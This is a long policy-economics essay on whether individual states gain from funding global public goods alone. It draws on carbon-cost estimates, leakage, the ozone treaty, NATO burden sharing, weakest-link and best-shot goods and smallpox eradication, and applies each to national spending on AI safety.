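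Some people prefer the global figure for self-interested reasons. If each country counts only its own damage, all of them cut emissions too little, and Americans suffer from everyone else's emissions. If the United States uses the global figure, that might encourage other governments to do the same. Under the domestic benefit test, this argument needs evidence that other governments do respond this way. If they don't, the United States pays for cuts that mostly benefit other countries.

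Independent estimates of national damage vary widely. *Country-Level Social Cost of Carbon* (Ricke et al., 2018) put the worldwide figure at $417 a ton, of which $86 fell on India and $48 on the United States. It found that some cold countries, including Canada, would benefit from warming. The American share is about 12 percent of the total, but $48 is close to the worldwide figure the Obama administration had used.

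Since 2025, US policy has been to avoid putting a dollar figure on climate damage. The White House's *Unleashing American Energy* (2025) ordered a review of the social cost of carbon. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a law plainly requires it, to look normally only at domestic effects, and not to put a money value on them. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that this ended the use of the $190 figure.

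Clark's main reason is that dollar estimates of some benefits are uncertain, and he argues that they mislead the public when an agency sets them against more concrete costs. But leaving a benefit out treats it as zero, which is also an estimate and may be a worse one. Clark's objection would be much more damaging to AI safety, because there is no historical record of catastrophes on which to base an estimate. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 has a more useful answer, which is to do a break-even analysis.

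### Could a large country gain by cutting carbon alone?

The economists Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, argue that domestic damage has been badly underestimated. They ask how far a country should cut its own emissions if it cares only about its own economy and expects no one else to change course. The answer is to keep cutting until the next ton costs as much to avoid as it would cost the country in damage. In their notation this is

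−*Y*′(*T*) × *S*′(*E*) = *C*′(*D*).

*Y*′(*T*) is the change in national output from a small rise in global temperature *T*, and it is negative. *S*′(*E*) is how much another ton of emissions *E* warms the planet. Together they make up the domestic cost of carbon. On the right, *C*′(*D*) is the cost of avoiding one more ton when a share *D* of the economy is already carbon-free. A world government would use the same formula but add up the damage in every country.

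Bilal and Känzig estimate climate damage using the temperature of the whole planet, which varies naturally with events like El Niño. Most earlier studies instead compared a country's output in years when that country was unusually hot or cool. Bilal and Känzig predict each year's global temperature from the two years before it and treat the error as a shock. They then track output per person for the next ten years, using data from 1960 to 2019 and controlling for recessions, world growth, oil prices and interest rates. A 1°C shock lowers output per person by more than 10 percent at the peak of its effect, in both the United States and the European Union.

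They put this into a model of economic growth with a discount rate of 2 percent, and get a domestic cost of carbon of $226 a ton for the United States and $216 for the European Union. When they use local temperatures instead, they get only $22 and $28.

The paper uses a curve from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, for the cost of cutting emissions. On that curve, about 23 percent of the economy can go carbon-free at no net cost. Because the remaining cuts would happen gradually up to 2050, the paper lowers the American damage figure from $226 to $182 a ton. At $182 a ton, the United States should decarbonise 86 percent of its economy for its own sake. If damages are instead estimated from local temperature, it should decarbonise only about 30 percent.

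| Damage to the country or the world, per ton | Source | A cut costing $40 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| $1 to $7, United States | First Trump administration | Fails |
| $22, United States | Bilal and Känzig, local temperature | Fails |
| $48, United States | Ricke and colleagues | Passes |
| $190, world | Biden administration | Passes |
| $226, United States | Bilal and Känzig, global temperature | Passes |

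The figures use different years' dollars and different discount rates, so small gaps between them mean little. But the last two rows show that Bilal and Känzig's estimate of the damage to Americans alone is higher than even the Biden administration's estimate for the whole world. If their estimate is right, the long argument over standing mattered less than the size of the damage.

There are good reasons to doubt this estimate. It relies on about sixty years of data, and a global shock reaches every country at once, so there is no unaffected country to compare with. Some other worldwide event that coincided with warm years could account for part of the effect, though the controls should catch the most obvious candidates. The temperature shocks in the data are also temporary and only a small fraction of a degree. Scaling their effects up to lasting warming of 2°C assumes that people adapt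 no better to a permanent change than to a bad year.

That 2°C scenario leaves American and European output 51 percent lower in 2100 than it would otherwise have been. *Climate determinism reborn* (2025) concludes that climate change will affect economic growth but is unlikely to change its course, which seems hard to reconcile with a loss of half of output.

Bilal and Känzig say their figures are so much larger because studies of local temperature miss the most destructive events. Heatwaves, droughts and storms, they argue, correlate with high global temperature but only weakly with local temperature. This mechanism is plausible, but the sample is still short, and they themselves recommend some caution because the margins of error are wide.

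Their conclusion could hold even if the damage estimate were substantially wrong. The cost curve rises fairly steadily, so if the true damage were half of $182, the United States should still decarbonise about 55 percent of its economy by itself. If the local-temperature figures are correct, however, the traditional view is right, and acting alone achieves little beyond the emissions cuts that are already free.

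Even on their figures, self-interest justifies much less action than would be best for everyone. They put worldwide damage at $1,367 a ton, of which the United States bears about 17 percent. In the earlier condition, *s* is therefore 0.17, so Americans gain from paying alone only if the world as a whole gains about six times the cost. They add that unilateral cuts may not be worthwhile at all for smaller economies.

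### When the pollution moves abroad

The calculation also takes other countries' emissions as fixed. But a carbon tax in one country might push steelmakers to another, where they emit just as much. Economists call it leakage when a restricted activity moves to places without the restriction. The country with the tax then loses the industry and gets less climate benefit than calculated.

Measured leakage has been modest so far. *Does the EU Emissions Trading System Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan, 2019) examined trade flows and found no evidence of leakage. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, 2015) found that the emissions from producing goods that countries with Kyoto targets imported from countries without them were about 8 percent higher. The European result is only partly reassuring, because permits were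 cheap for much of the period and many factories received them free. A policy strict enough to remove 86 percent of emissions would give firms a far stronger reason to leave.

If 30 percent of the avoided emissions reappeared abroad, the benefit per ton in Bilal and Känzig's calculation would fall from $182 to $127. The best unilateral policy would then decarbonize less of the economy, but still around two-thirds of it. A government can also respond to this leakage by taxing the carbon in imports, which Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2024) describe as a second-best policy for governments that don't expect global cooperation.

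DuPont warned that CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty unless participation was broad. The ozone negotiators took this risk, known as leakage, seriously and included trade sanctions in the Montreal Protocol. Computing can also move abroad, so compute controls face a similar risk.

### How AI safety compares

AI safety research looks closer in cost to protecting the ozone layer than to cutting carbon emissions. The $10 billion programme considered earlier costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, and it doesn't require the public to change how they live. Its benefits would also come sooner than those of controlling either pollutant. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, a death avoided a century from now counts for about a thousandth of one avoided today, which is why the ozone benefits shrank so much at a high rate. The same rate at most halves the benefit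 of preventing a catastrophe within ten years, the case Shulman and Thornley consider.

The EPA knew far more about what the ozone treaty would achieve than anyone knows about what spending on AI safety would achieve. The agency knew roughly how many cancers follow from a given loss of ozone. When it varied that relationship within its statistical error, the value of the lives saved by the treaty ranged from $1.8 trillion to $6.1 trillion, a factor of about three. For AI, Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of how much risk $10 billion removes differs from Jones's baseline by a factor of 125. No choice of discount rate or of whose harm to count can make up for that uncertainty. The dispute over local and global temperature is a closer parallel, since it also depends on a damage estimate that experts have not agreed on.

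A ton of CFCs does the same damage whoever releases it, so a country responsible for half of the emissions can prevent half of the damage by stopping. But if one badly controlled AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself, a country that makes half of the world's systems safe might remove much less than half of the risk.

Compute controls have more in common with carbon policy than with limits on CFCs. Computing power, like energy, goes into a great many products, so a tight limit on it would have effects across the economy. DuPont could also sell its customers a substitute for CFCs, whereas a chipmaker that loses a foreign buyer to export rules may have no substitute to offer.

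The invention of CFC substitutes is a better comparison for safety research than the ban on CFCs. A small country could never have cut America's emissions, but one of its chemists could have invented a cheap replacement that American firms would have bought. A state with no leading AI company could similarly pay for a safety technique that foreign developers adopt because it is cheap and improves their products. This would make its own people safer without a treaty. But in 1986 the chemical companies could already see which substitutes were likely to work, while AI researchers don't yet know which methods are likely to control much more powerful systems.

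## Free-riding and the size of the country

A small state could pay for a safety technique that everyone adopts, but it might do better to wait for a larger state to pay. Economists study this choice with a model called a contribution game, in which each state decides how much to spend on something that benefits all of them. In the simplest version, the state with the most to gain pays for everything, but real alliances share costs more evenly.

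### Two states, one total

Let *Q* be the total amount of safety that all states buy, at a cost of 1 per unit. State *i* gains

*bᵢ* × ln(*Q*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *bᵢ* measures how much the state has at stake. With this formula, the next unit of safety is worth *bᵢ*/*Q* to the state, so each unit is worth less than the one before. The state should keep buying until the next unit is worth exactly the 1 that it costs, which happens when *Q* = *bᵢ*.

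Suppose *b* is 30 for a large state and 10 for a small one. The small state would buy 10 units if it were alone. But the large state buys 30, and another unit is then worth to the small state only a third of what it costs, so the small state buys nothing. The two states together gain 40/*Q* from the next unit, so the best total for the pair is 40 units.

| Outcome | Large state pays | Small state pays | Large state's net gain | Small state's net gain |
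|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each looks after itself | 30 | 0 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| Each pays in proportion to its stake | 30 | 10 | 80.7 | 26.9 |

The missing 10 units reduce the pair's net gain by only about 1.5, because the large state, with three quarters of the stake, already buys most of what they need. If ten equal states had a stake of 4 each, the best total would still be 40, but together they would stop at 4 and lose more than half of the possible net gain. AI safety is therefore better funded in a world where one country has a very large stake in it than in a world where many countries have moderate stakes.

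Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the great by the small. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) illustrates it with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. At first, each buys its own defence. Once they are allies, each has more defence than it wants at the price, so both cut back until Big Atlantis supplies all of it. "Exploitation" is a strong word, since the large state still has a net gain of 72.

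The small state would also reject a seemingly fair deal in which it paid a quarter of the cost to match its quarter of the stake, because its net gain would fall from 34.0 to 26.9. It would pay at most about 2.9 to raise the total from 30 to 40. A large state that insists on proportional shares may therefore get nothing from the small one.

### What an extra dollar achieves

Suppose the small state's government spends 5 anyway, perhaps because voters demand it. The large state still wants a total of 30, so it cuts its own spending to 25. Economists call this complete crowding out. The small state's spending saves the large state money but makes nobody safer, because the total hasn't changed.

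Crowding out is complete only if, as the formula assumes, a state's wealth has no effect on how much safety it wants. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that free defence from an ally works like extra income. A country usually spends part of any extra income on defence and part on other things, so it cuts its own defence by less than its ally provides. In an emergency it may not cut back at all. Between 1941 and 1944, for example, American mobilisation gave Britain far more allied military strength, but Britain kept up its own war effort.

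A second result, which economists call the neutrality result, is that moving income between people who contribute to a public good leaves the total contribution unchanged. Peter Warr showed this in 1983, and *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended his finding. For example, two states might have incomes of 100 and 80, and each might value the product of its own consumption and total safety. Each state would then contribute until its consumption equals total safety.

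| Incomes | Contributions | Total safety | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 80 | 40 and 20 | 60 | 60 and 60 |
| 90 and 90 | 30 and 30 | 60 | 60 and 60 |
| 130 and 50 | 65 and 0 | 65 | 65 and 50 |

In the second row, the richer state has given the poorer one 10. The poorer state contributes 10 more, the richer state contributes 10 less, and everything else stays the same. If the United States gave an ally $100 million for a testing laboratory that the ally was going to fund anyway, the ally could use the grant for the laboratory and spend its own $100 million on roads.

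Neutrality fails in the third row. The poorer state has lost 30, more than the 20 it was contributing, so it drops out and the total changes. Neutrality holds only among states that contribute both before and after the transfer. Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review several other ways it can fail. A transfer can change prices, for instance by bidding up the wages of scarce researchers. Contributors may also value their own gift and not only the total, a motive the economist James Andreoni called warm glow. For example, a government that wants credit for having its own safety institute will not close it just because another country has opened one.

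Neutrality can hold even when states fund different projects. Suppose one state pays only for model testing, a second only for research on controlling AI systems, and a third for both. If the first state becomes poorer and the second richer, the third can move money from control research to testing and restore total spending on each.

Faias and colleagues describe one of the failures, a case with three parties in which only one contributes to the public good. If the other two each give the contributor $1, its income rises by $2 and it will spend some of that on the public good. All three are better off if the increase in the public good is worth more than $1 to each donor. Small states that would never run a safety programme might similarly gain by helping a large state expand its own. They would have to act together, and the large state would have to spend enough of the money on safety.

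Some economists have called the neutrality result "apparently implausible", and it is probably wrong as a forecast for AI safety. It depends on every government knowing what the others spend and adjusting its own budget in response. Governments set budgets a year or more ahead and often can't tell which foreign AI spending counts as safety. They are more likely to offset a large, visible programme that does exactly what they had planned to do.

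### Who pays for NATO

The best-known test of these ideas is NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser set out to explain why its European members spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did in 1964, even though they were closer to the Soviet Union and less able to defend themselves alone.

| Country | National income, 1964 ($ billion) | Defence share of income |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0% |
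| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0% |
| France | 73.4 | 6.7% |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7% |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3% |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8% |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7% |

Across all 14 members in their data, the correlation between the rankings by income and by defence share is about 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars in Africa, it is about 0.73. But the pattern is much weaker than in the two-state game. The United States had 60 percent of the members' combined income and accounted for 71 percent of the spending, and every other member spent something.

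Later evidence is less favourable to the theory. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no sign that poor allies were free-riding on rich ones between 1999 and 2009, and the first such sign in 2010. They also found that after 2002 members' shares of the cost no longer matched their shares of the benefit.

Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *The Exploitation Hypothesis in a Public Good Economy*, explain why income may be a poor guide to how much a state pays. A state also pays more if it cares more about the result or can produce it more cheaply, and these factors can offset the effect of income. In one of their examples, a state has twice the income of another but cares less about the public good, and both pay a quarter of their income. If they cared equally, the richer state would pay half of its income and the poorer one nothing.

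Greece and Turkey, which were in dispute with each other, spent 3.6 and 3.7 percent of GDP on their armed forces in 2000, while Britain spent 2.4 percent and Germany 1.5 percent. That year Denmark spent a larger share of its GDP on peacekeeping than any other NATO member, although its economy ranked 13th of 18 in size. In the contribution game, *b* is not the same as GDP, so a medium-sized country whose public is unusually worried about AI could have a larger *b* than a bigger country whose public is not.

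The third effect, cheaper production, can be a disadvantage for countries with strong AI research. Buchholz and Sandler call it a "curse" because, if two states have the same income and preferences, the one that is better at producing the public good contributes more and ends up worse off than the other. The United States has the leading AI companies and many of the researchers, so other governments have an extra reason to let it fund AI safety alone.

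NATO members have tried to address uneven contributions by setting spending targets. According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), they agreed in 2014 to aim for 2 percent of GDP. In 2025 they replaced this with 3.5 percent for defence by 2035, plus 1.5 percent for related areas. NATO (2026) reports that European members and Canada are already spending more. But Holcner (2026), in *NATO Members Spending Commitments and their Defense Burden*, finds structural differences between members and argues that a country's past spending helps show how credible its promises are.

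The recent increase is hard to interpret. European governments may see a greater threat from Russia, which raises their *b*, or they may expect less help from the United States and so be undoing some of their earlier free-riding. NATO is also an imperfect test because a national army protects its own country before its allies. A published safety technique is largely as useful abroad as at home, so the incentive to wait for someone else could be stronger for AI safety research than for defence.

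### The same programme in a smaller country

The $10 billion AI programme considered earlier breaks even for the United States if it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The table below shows a new calculation that applies Shulman and Thornley's method to Britain and New Zealand, with the same death toll, ten-year delay and 7 percent discount rate.

The official value of a life differs between countries. The American figure is $11.8 million, while British transport officials use a little over £2 million (about $3 million) and New Zealand's use NZ$12.5 million (about $7 million).

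| State | Population | Break-even if a life is worth $7 million | Break-even at the official value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 330 million | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 109,000 |
| United Kingdom | 69 million | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 5,800 |
| New Zealand | 5.3 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

At official values of a life, the programme has to achieve about 19 times as much to be worth funding for Britain as for the United States. Britain's smaller population accounts for a factor of nearly five, and its lower official value of a life accounts for a factor of four. A British health official might set a stricter test, since the body that approves treatments for the health service uses a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life.

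On Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate, spending $10 billion reduces the risk by 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000. That reduction is more than enough to justify the spending for the United States. It is enough for Britain only if British lives are valued at the American figure, and New Zealand would need a reduction nearly eight times as large. On their minimum estimate of 1 in 40,000, only the United States should pay.

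New Zealand would never consider a $10 billion programme, and Britain's actual decision concerned about £120 million, or roughly $160 million. At the British value of a life, that sum breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 360,000. The required risk reduction per dollar is the same as for a $10 billion programme, about 1.4 times Shulman and Thornley's preferred average. A smaller state therefore needs better projects, and whether it can find them depends on whether the first few million dollars achieve more per dollar than the later billions.

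Jones's model of total spending leads to the same question. His condition for spending nothing can be extended to smaller states, although he doesn't do this himself. In his baseline, the product that must exceed 1 for spending to be worthwhile is 3 by his approximation and about 4.2 by his exact formula. Now take a state with the same income per head but only a fraction *k* of US GDP. If it spends 1 percent of its GDP, it buys only *k* times as much safety as the United States would, so it should spend something only if

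*k* × 4.2 > 1.

The state's GDP therefore has to be at least about 24 percent of US GDP, or somewhat over $7 trillion. China meets this threshold, and so would the European Union if it acted as one state, but Germany, Japan, India and Britain do not. Correcting the mismatch of units in his model lowers the product to 0.42 and raises the threshold to about 2.4 times US GDP, so on his baseline risk no single country should pay. If the starting risk is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the corrected threshold is a little under half of US GDP.

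The cut-off is this sharp because, on Jones's curve, the second $10 billion removes almost exactly as much risk as the first, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later one is either. But research funders usually try to pay for the most promising projects first. If the risk removed instead grew with the square root of spending, four times the money would remove twice the risk. A year of US GDP would still remove half of the removable risk, as Jones assumes, but the first $10 billion would remove 0.0045 points, about 40 times as much as on his curve.

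Under this assumption, even the smallest state would gain from spending something on AI safety. The table uses a value of life of $7 million for the United States and New Zealand, and $3 million for Britain.

| State | Best total spending for its own population |
|---|---|
| United States | $21 billion |
| United Kingdom | $170 million |
| New Zealand | $5 million |

The British figure is close to the £120 million that HM Treasury announced, but this is a coincidence, because the square-root curve is made up.

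These are the totals that each state would want the whole world to spend, just as the two states in the contribution game wanted 30 and 10. Britain's next dollar would bring British people about $1.30 of benefit if all other countries together had spent only $100 million, but only about 9 cents if the United States had spent its $21 billion. A small state can therefore justify funding good early projects, but only if larger states have left them undone. A British minister who wants to pass the domestic benefit test should look for useful work that the United States is neglecting, and stop paying for it if the United States takes it over.

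### When going first discourages others

Some governments hope to set an example by doing more than their own interest requires. Michael Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, examined what happens when one country does this by cutting pollution. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, explains that when one country does more, further effort becomes less valuable to the others, so they do less. Total pollution then falls by less than the leader's cut, and in the worst case it may rise. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmentalists to push their government into acting alone.

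Suppose two equal states each value the next unit of safety at 12 minus the total supplied so far, and a state's own next unit costs it as much as the number of units it has already supplied. Each supplies 4. The total is then 8, so another unit is worth 4 to each state and costs 4, and neither gains by changing. If the first state raises its supply to 6, the second cuts back to 3, and the total rises by only 1. The first state ends up 6.5 worse off and the second 7 better off.

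Half of the leader's extra effort is lost in this example because the value of each additional unit of safety falls as fast as its cost rises. If costs rise more steeply, the follower saves less by cutting back, and less of the effort is lost. All of the extra effort was lost in the earlier game with stakes of 30 and 10 because the cost of a unit never rises in that game.

### When going first encourages others

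A leader can avoid this problem by making its extra effort conditional on the other state's contribution. In the two-state game, suppose the large state buys its usual 30 units and promises to add 3 more for every unit the small state buys. The small state now gets 4 units for the price of 1, so it buys 2.5. The large state adds 7.5, and the total reaches the ideal 40. The small state's net gain rises from 34.0 to 34.4 and the large state's from 72.0 to 73.2. Faias and colleagues cite a more general result, that small matching grants make every party better off if all of them already contribute.

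The large state has to make its promise binding, because once the small state has paid for its 2.5 units, the large state would be tempted to supply only 27.5 and stop at its preferred total of 30. Matching is also much less generous than going first, because the large state has to be willing to withhold the extra 7.5 if the small state doesn't pay, even though both would then be less safe.

Followers might also contribute out of a sense of fairness. The economist Robert Sugden studied a rule under which people feel obliged to contribute if others do their part. If everyone agrees on what each should give, the group reaches an efficient outcome. Laboratory experiments show that many people behave somewhat like this. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put students in groups of four and gave each 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared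 project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member, so the group gained but the contributor lost. About half of the students gave more when the others gave more, though many gave a little less than the others did. Nearly a third gave nothing whatever the others did.

The effect of a leader in such experiments tends to be modest. *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden, 2003) reports an experiment in which players could invest in something that profited them but harmed the group. When a leader set a good example, the followers invested about 13 percent less in the harmful option. This effect is in the opposite direction to Hoel's, but it would be hard to justify a large national sacrifice with it. The players were students risking small sums, while a finance minister has to answer to voters and may see the leader as a rival.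 Faias and colleagues mention an experiment in which a shared group identity raised contributions, but rival governments have little shared identity.

A country that leads can also reveal what it knows about costs. In Brandt's model, one country privately discovers that cutting pollution is cheap, and costs are similar everywhere. Other countries have no reason to believe an announcement, but they can infer low costs from large cuts. In the example with equal states, suppose the leader's effort of 6 convinces the follower that safety costs half as much as it had thought. The follower's best response is now 4 instead of 3, so it no longer reduces its effort.

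Without that similarity in costs, a country would instead prefer others to think its costs are high, because they would then expect less from it and do more themselves.

*Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games* (Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund, 2007) tested the role of information in leading by example. One player contributed first while a second player watched. In some rounds only the leader knew how much contributions would pay, and in others both players knew. Leading by example raised total contributions when only the leader knew the payoff, but had no effect when both players knew it. The followers seem to have responded more to what the leader's choice revealed about the payoff than to the leader's generosity.

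This result is encouraging for AI safety because governments know so little about which measures work. A state that pays for a method, shows that it works and publishes the cost gives others a reason to use it. But the effect depends on what the state publishes. Free testing software lowers the cost of each test, so another government may run more tests. A test report on a particular model, like those of the AI Security Institute, gives other governments less reason to test that model themselves. This is crowding out, though it may be sensible if the first test was good.

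Brandt warns that if governments differ in how strongly they expect others to respond, the one with the highest expectations will move first, and it is also the one most likely to have overestimated the response. He compares this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overvalued the prize. A government that is alone in expecting others to follow should therefore lower its estimate before it commits the money.

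## Whether the best, the combined or the weakest effort decides the outcome

In the contribution game, a dollar spent on safety counts the same whoever spends it, but AI safety doesn't always work that way. If researchers in one country discover how to control a dangerous kind of AI system, failed attempts elsewhere hardly matter. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, it may happen even when all the others are careful. A state's reason to pay alone depends a good deal on which of these situations it is in.

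### Three ways to build a wall

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other cases, in which only the largest or only the smallest contribution counts. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the defences of a city to explain the difference.

Suppose the citizens build one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work. The wall is then a total-effort public good. If each citizen instead builds one stretch, and attackers climb over the lowest, protection depends on the least careful contributor, which makes the wall a weakest-link good. If the citizens build several complete walls, protection depends only on whoever builds the highest, which makes it a single-best-effort good.

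The economist Scott Barrett applied this distinction to global problems. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, gives some of his examples. One country could build a missile system that deflects an asteroid. Slowing climate change requires most of the large countries, but not one as small as Monaco. Eradicating polio requires every country.

The table shows the outcome under each rule for the earlier game, in which a large state has a stake of 30 and a small state has a stake of 10. The formula for gains and the cost of 1 per unit are unchanged. In the weakest-link row, both states build as high as the small one is willing to go.

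| Type of good | Large state pays | Small state pays | Level of safety | Large state's net gain | Small state's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | 30 | 0 | 30 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| Total effort | 30 | 0 | 30 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| Weakest link | 10 | 10 | 10 | 59.1 | 13.0 |

Under the first two rules, the large state can buy the 30 units it wants, whatever the small state does. It can't do this with a weakest-link good, because raising its own stretch of wall above 10 achieves nothing while the small state's stretch stays at 10. Self-interest therefore gives a state the strongest reason to act alone on single-best-effort goods and the weakest on weakest-link goods.

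Hirshleifer reached the apparently opposite conclusion that states fall furthest short of the ideal amount when only the best single effort counts, less short when the total counts, and least short when the weakest effort counts. Suppose two states each have a stake of 20. The best height for a single wall is 40 units, but either state would stop at 20. If each has to build its own stretch, neither can leave the work to the other. Both choose 20 units, which is also the best height for the two together, because raising both stretches costs twice as much as raising a single wall. In experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same pattern, with the least free-riding when the smallest contribution counted and the most when the largest did.

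The two conclusions are compatible. A state can secure a single-best-effort good by itself, but for that reason it may wait for another state to do so. Hirshleifer's favourable result for weakest-link goods depends on the states being alike. If two states have stakes of 30 and 10, the best height is 20 each, but they reach only 10. Varian shows that the problem gets worse as a group whose members have different costs grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a member for whom care is very expensive. States with AI programmes differ greatly in what they stand to lose and in what caution costs them, so Varian's result seems the better guide.

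The large state could instead pay to raise the small state's wall along with its own. Raising both stretches from 10 to 15 would cost it 10 and be worth 12.2, a net gain of 2.2. But if the small state expects this help, it may stop building the 10 units it would otherwise have built. Paying for both stretches from the ground up would leave the large state with a net gain of only 51.2, less than the 59.1 it started with. The large state therefore has to make its help conditional on the small state building its usual share.

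### Which kind of good is AI safety?

Discovering a safety method is mostly a single-best-effort good. Once someone has published a method, others can copy it fairly cheaply, so a state that gains enough can pay for the research and succeed without help. But nobody knows in advance which attempt will work. If a British laboratory has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem, adding a Japanese laboratory with an independent 30 percent chance raises the odds that at least one succeeds to 51 percent. That gain of 21 percentage points is smaller than the first laboratory's 30 but still substantial. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) uses the term "better-shot" for goods that fall between total effort and single best effort, and much AI safety research probably belongs in this category. A state therefore has less reason to wait for others' research than it would if only one attempt could matter.

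Getting every developer to use the method is harder to classify. Misuse comes close to a pure weakest-link problem because attackers choose which model to use. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will look for a capable model that doesn't refuse, and stronger safeguards on all the other models won't stop him. The AI Security Institute's finding about Chinese open models suggests how long such safeguards remain useful. If an open model matches the hacking abilities of closed ones after four to seven months, safeguards on the closed models mainly delay misuse by that long. The gap matters more if a single user can do great damage, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that one motivated person with AI help might accomplish what once took a team of experts.

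Each programme adds its own risk of accidents and loss of control, so careful work in one country still removes some of the total risk. This is because these risks don't involve an attacker who looks for the worst-run programme.

Defending a country's own systems is hardly a global public good, since most of the benefit stays at home. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the defender's cost of protection, relative to what it could lose, is low enough compared with the attacker's cost relative to its gain. Otherwise the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to spend as much as it can.

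A country still has a weakest-link problem within its borders, because an attacker can get in through a badly run supplier. But its government can require hospitals and power companies to meet a standard, while no one has that authority over states.

### How much a careless rival matters

Safety work at home is usually still worthwhile even if a careless rival could cause the catastrophe anyway, as simple arithmetic with risks invented for illustration shows.

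Suppose two states each have an AI programme with an independent 2 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The world is safe only if both programmes are, and the chance of that is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04 percent, so the total risk is 3.96 percent. If the home state halves its own risk to 1 percent, the total falls to 2.98 percent.

| Rival's risk | Total risk if home risk is 2% | Total risk if home risk is 1% | Reduction in percentage points |
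|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.96% | 2.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 0.10 |

If the home state lowers its own risk by *d* and the rival's risk is *r*, the total falls by

*d* × (1 − *r*).

The home state's safety effort is wasted only if the rival's programme causes a catastrophe anyway. If the rival's risk of doing so rises fivefold, from 2 to 10 percent, the value of safety at home falls by only about 8 percent.

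The domestic benefit test counts expected lives, which depend on how many percentage points the total risk falls. The objection seems stronger than it is because people tend to think in proportions, and halving the home risk removes a quarter of the total risk in the top row of the table but only about 8 percent in the next. On the cautious American figures, a $10 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the total risk by 1 in 65,000. To do that, it has to lower the home state's own risk by 1 in 58,500 if the rival's risk is 10 percent, and by 1 in 32,500 if the rival's risk is 50 percent.

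A careless rival does give the home state more reason to spend on reducing the rival's risk. Halving that risk from 10 to 5 percent would lower the total risk from 11.8 to 6.9 percent. If the home state had a way to do this, it would gain about five times as much as it would from halving its own risk.

Independent risks therefore behave almost like a total-effort good, even though either programme could cause the catastrophe alone. But if the risks are perfectly correlated, because both programmes rely on the same methods and would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the weakest effort decides the outcome. The total risk is then 2 percent, and it stays at 2 percent if only the home state improves, because the rival still fails whenever it would have failed before. Real programmes are probably somewhere in between, since they have different staff and safeguards but draw on much of the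 same published research.

The order in which the programmes finish could also matter. Suppose only the first programme to reach some dangerous level of capability affects the outcome, and the rival has an 80 percent chance of being first. Lowering the risk from the home programme by 1 percentage point would then lower the total risk by only 0.2 points.

### Smallpox

Pandemic policy has examples of all these goods, and their costs and savings are better recorded than those of AI safety. Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, classify disease eradication as a weakest-link good because any country where the disease persists can prevent it. Smallpox eradication still saved the United States far more than it spent, even though a self-interested state might be expected to avoid such a project.

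Smallpox no longer circulated in the United States when the main campaign to eradicate it began in 1967, but travellers could bring it back, so Americans kept vaccinating. In 1968 the vaccinations cost $92.8 million. Vaccination and the reactions to it cost another $41.7 million in lost work, and checks on international traffic cost $14.5 million. A few smaller items brought the total to $150 million a year.

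Eradicating smallpox worldwide cost $298 million, of which the countries where it was still endemic paid $200 million and international donors paid $98 million. The United States could have paid the full amount and recovered it from two years of savings. Even at a 7 percent discount rate, with savings that began ten years later and continued indefinitely, eradication was worth about $1.1 billion to Americans, nearly four times its total cost. They received only about 11 percent of the world's estimated gain of $1.42 billion a year. When the total benefit is this much larger than the cost, a country can gain from paying the whole cost even if it receives only a small share of the benefit.

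The actual American contribution was much smaller. Broome, then the acting head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Congress in 1998 that it came to $32 million over ten years and that the United States had since recovered this sum every two and a half months. *Infectious Diseases* (1998), by GAO, the federal spending auditor, puts the contribution at about $130 million in 1997 dollars, roughly the same amount after inflation. It estimates that Americans had saved almost $17 billion by 1997, a real return of about 46 percent a year.

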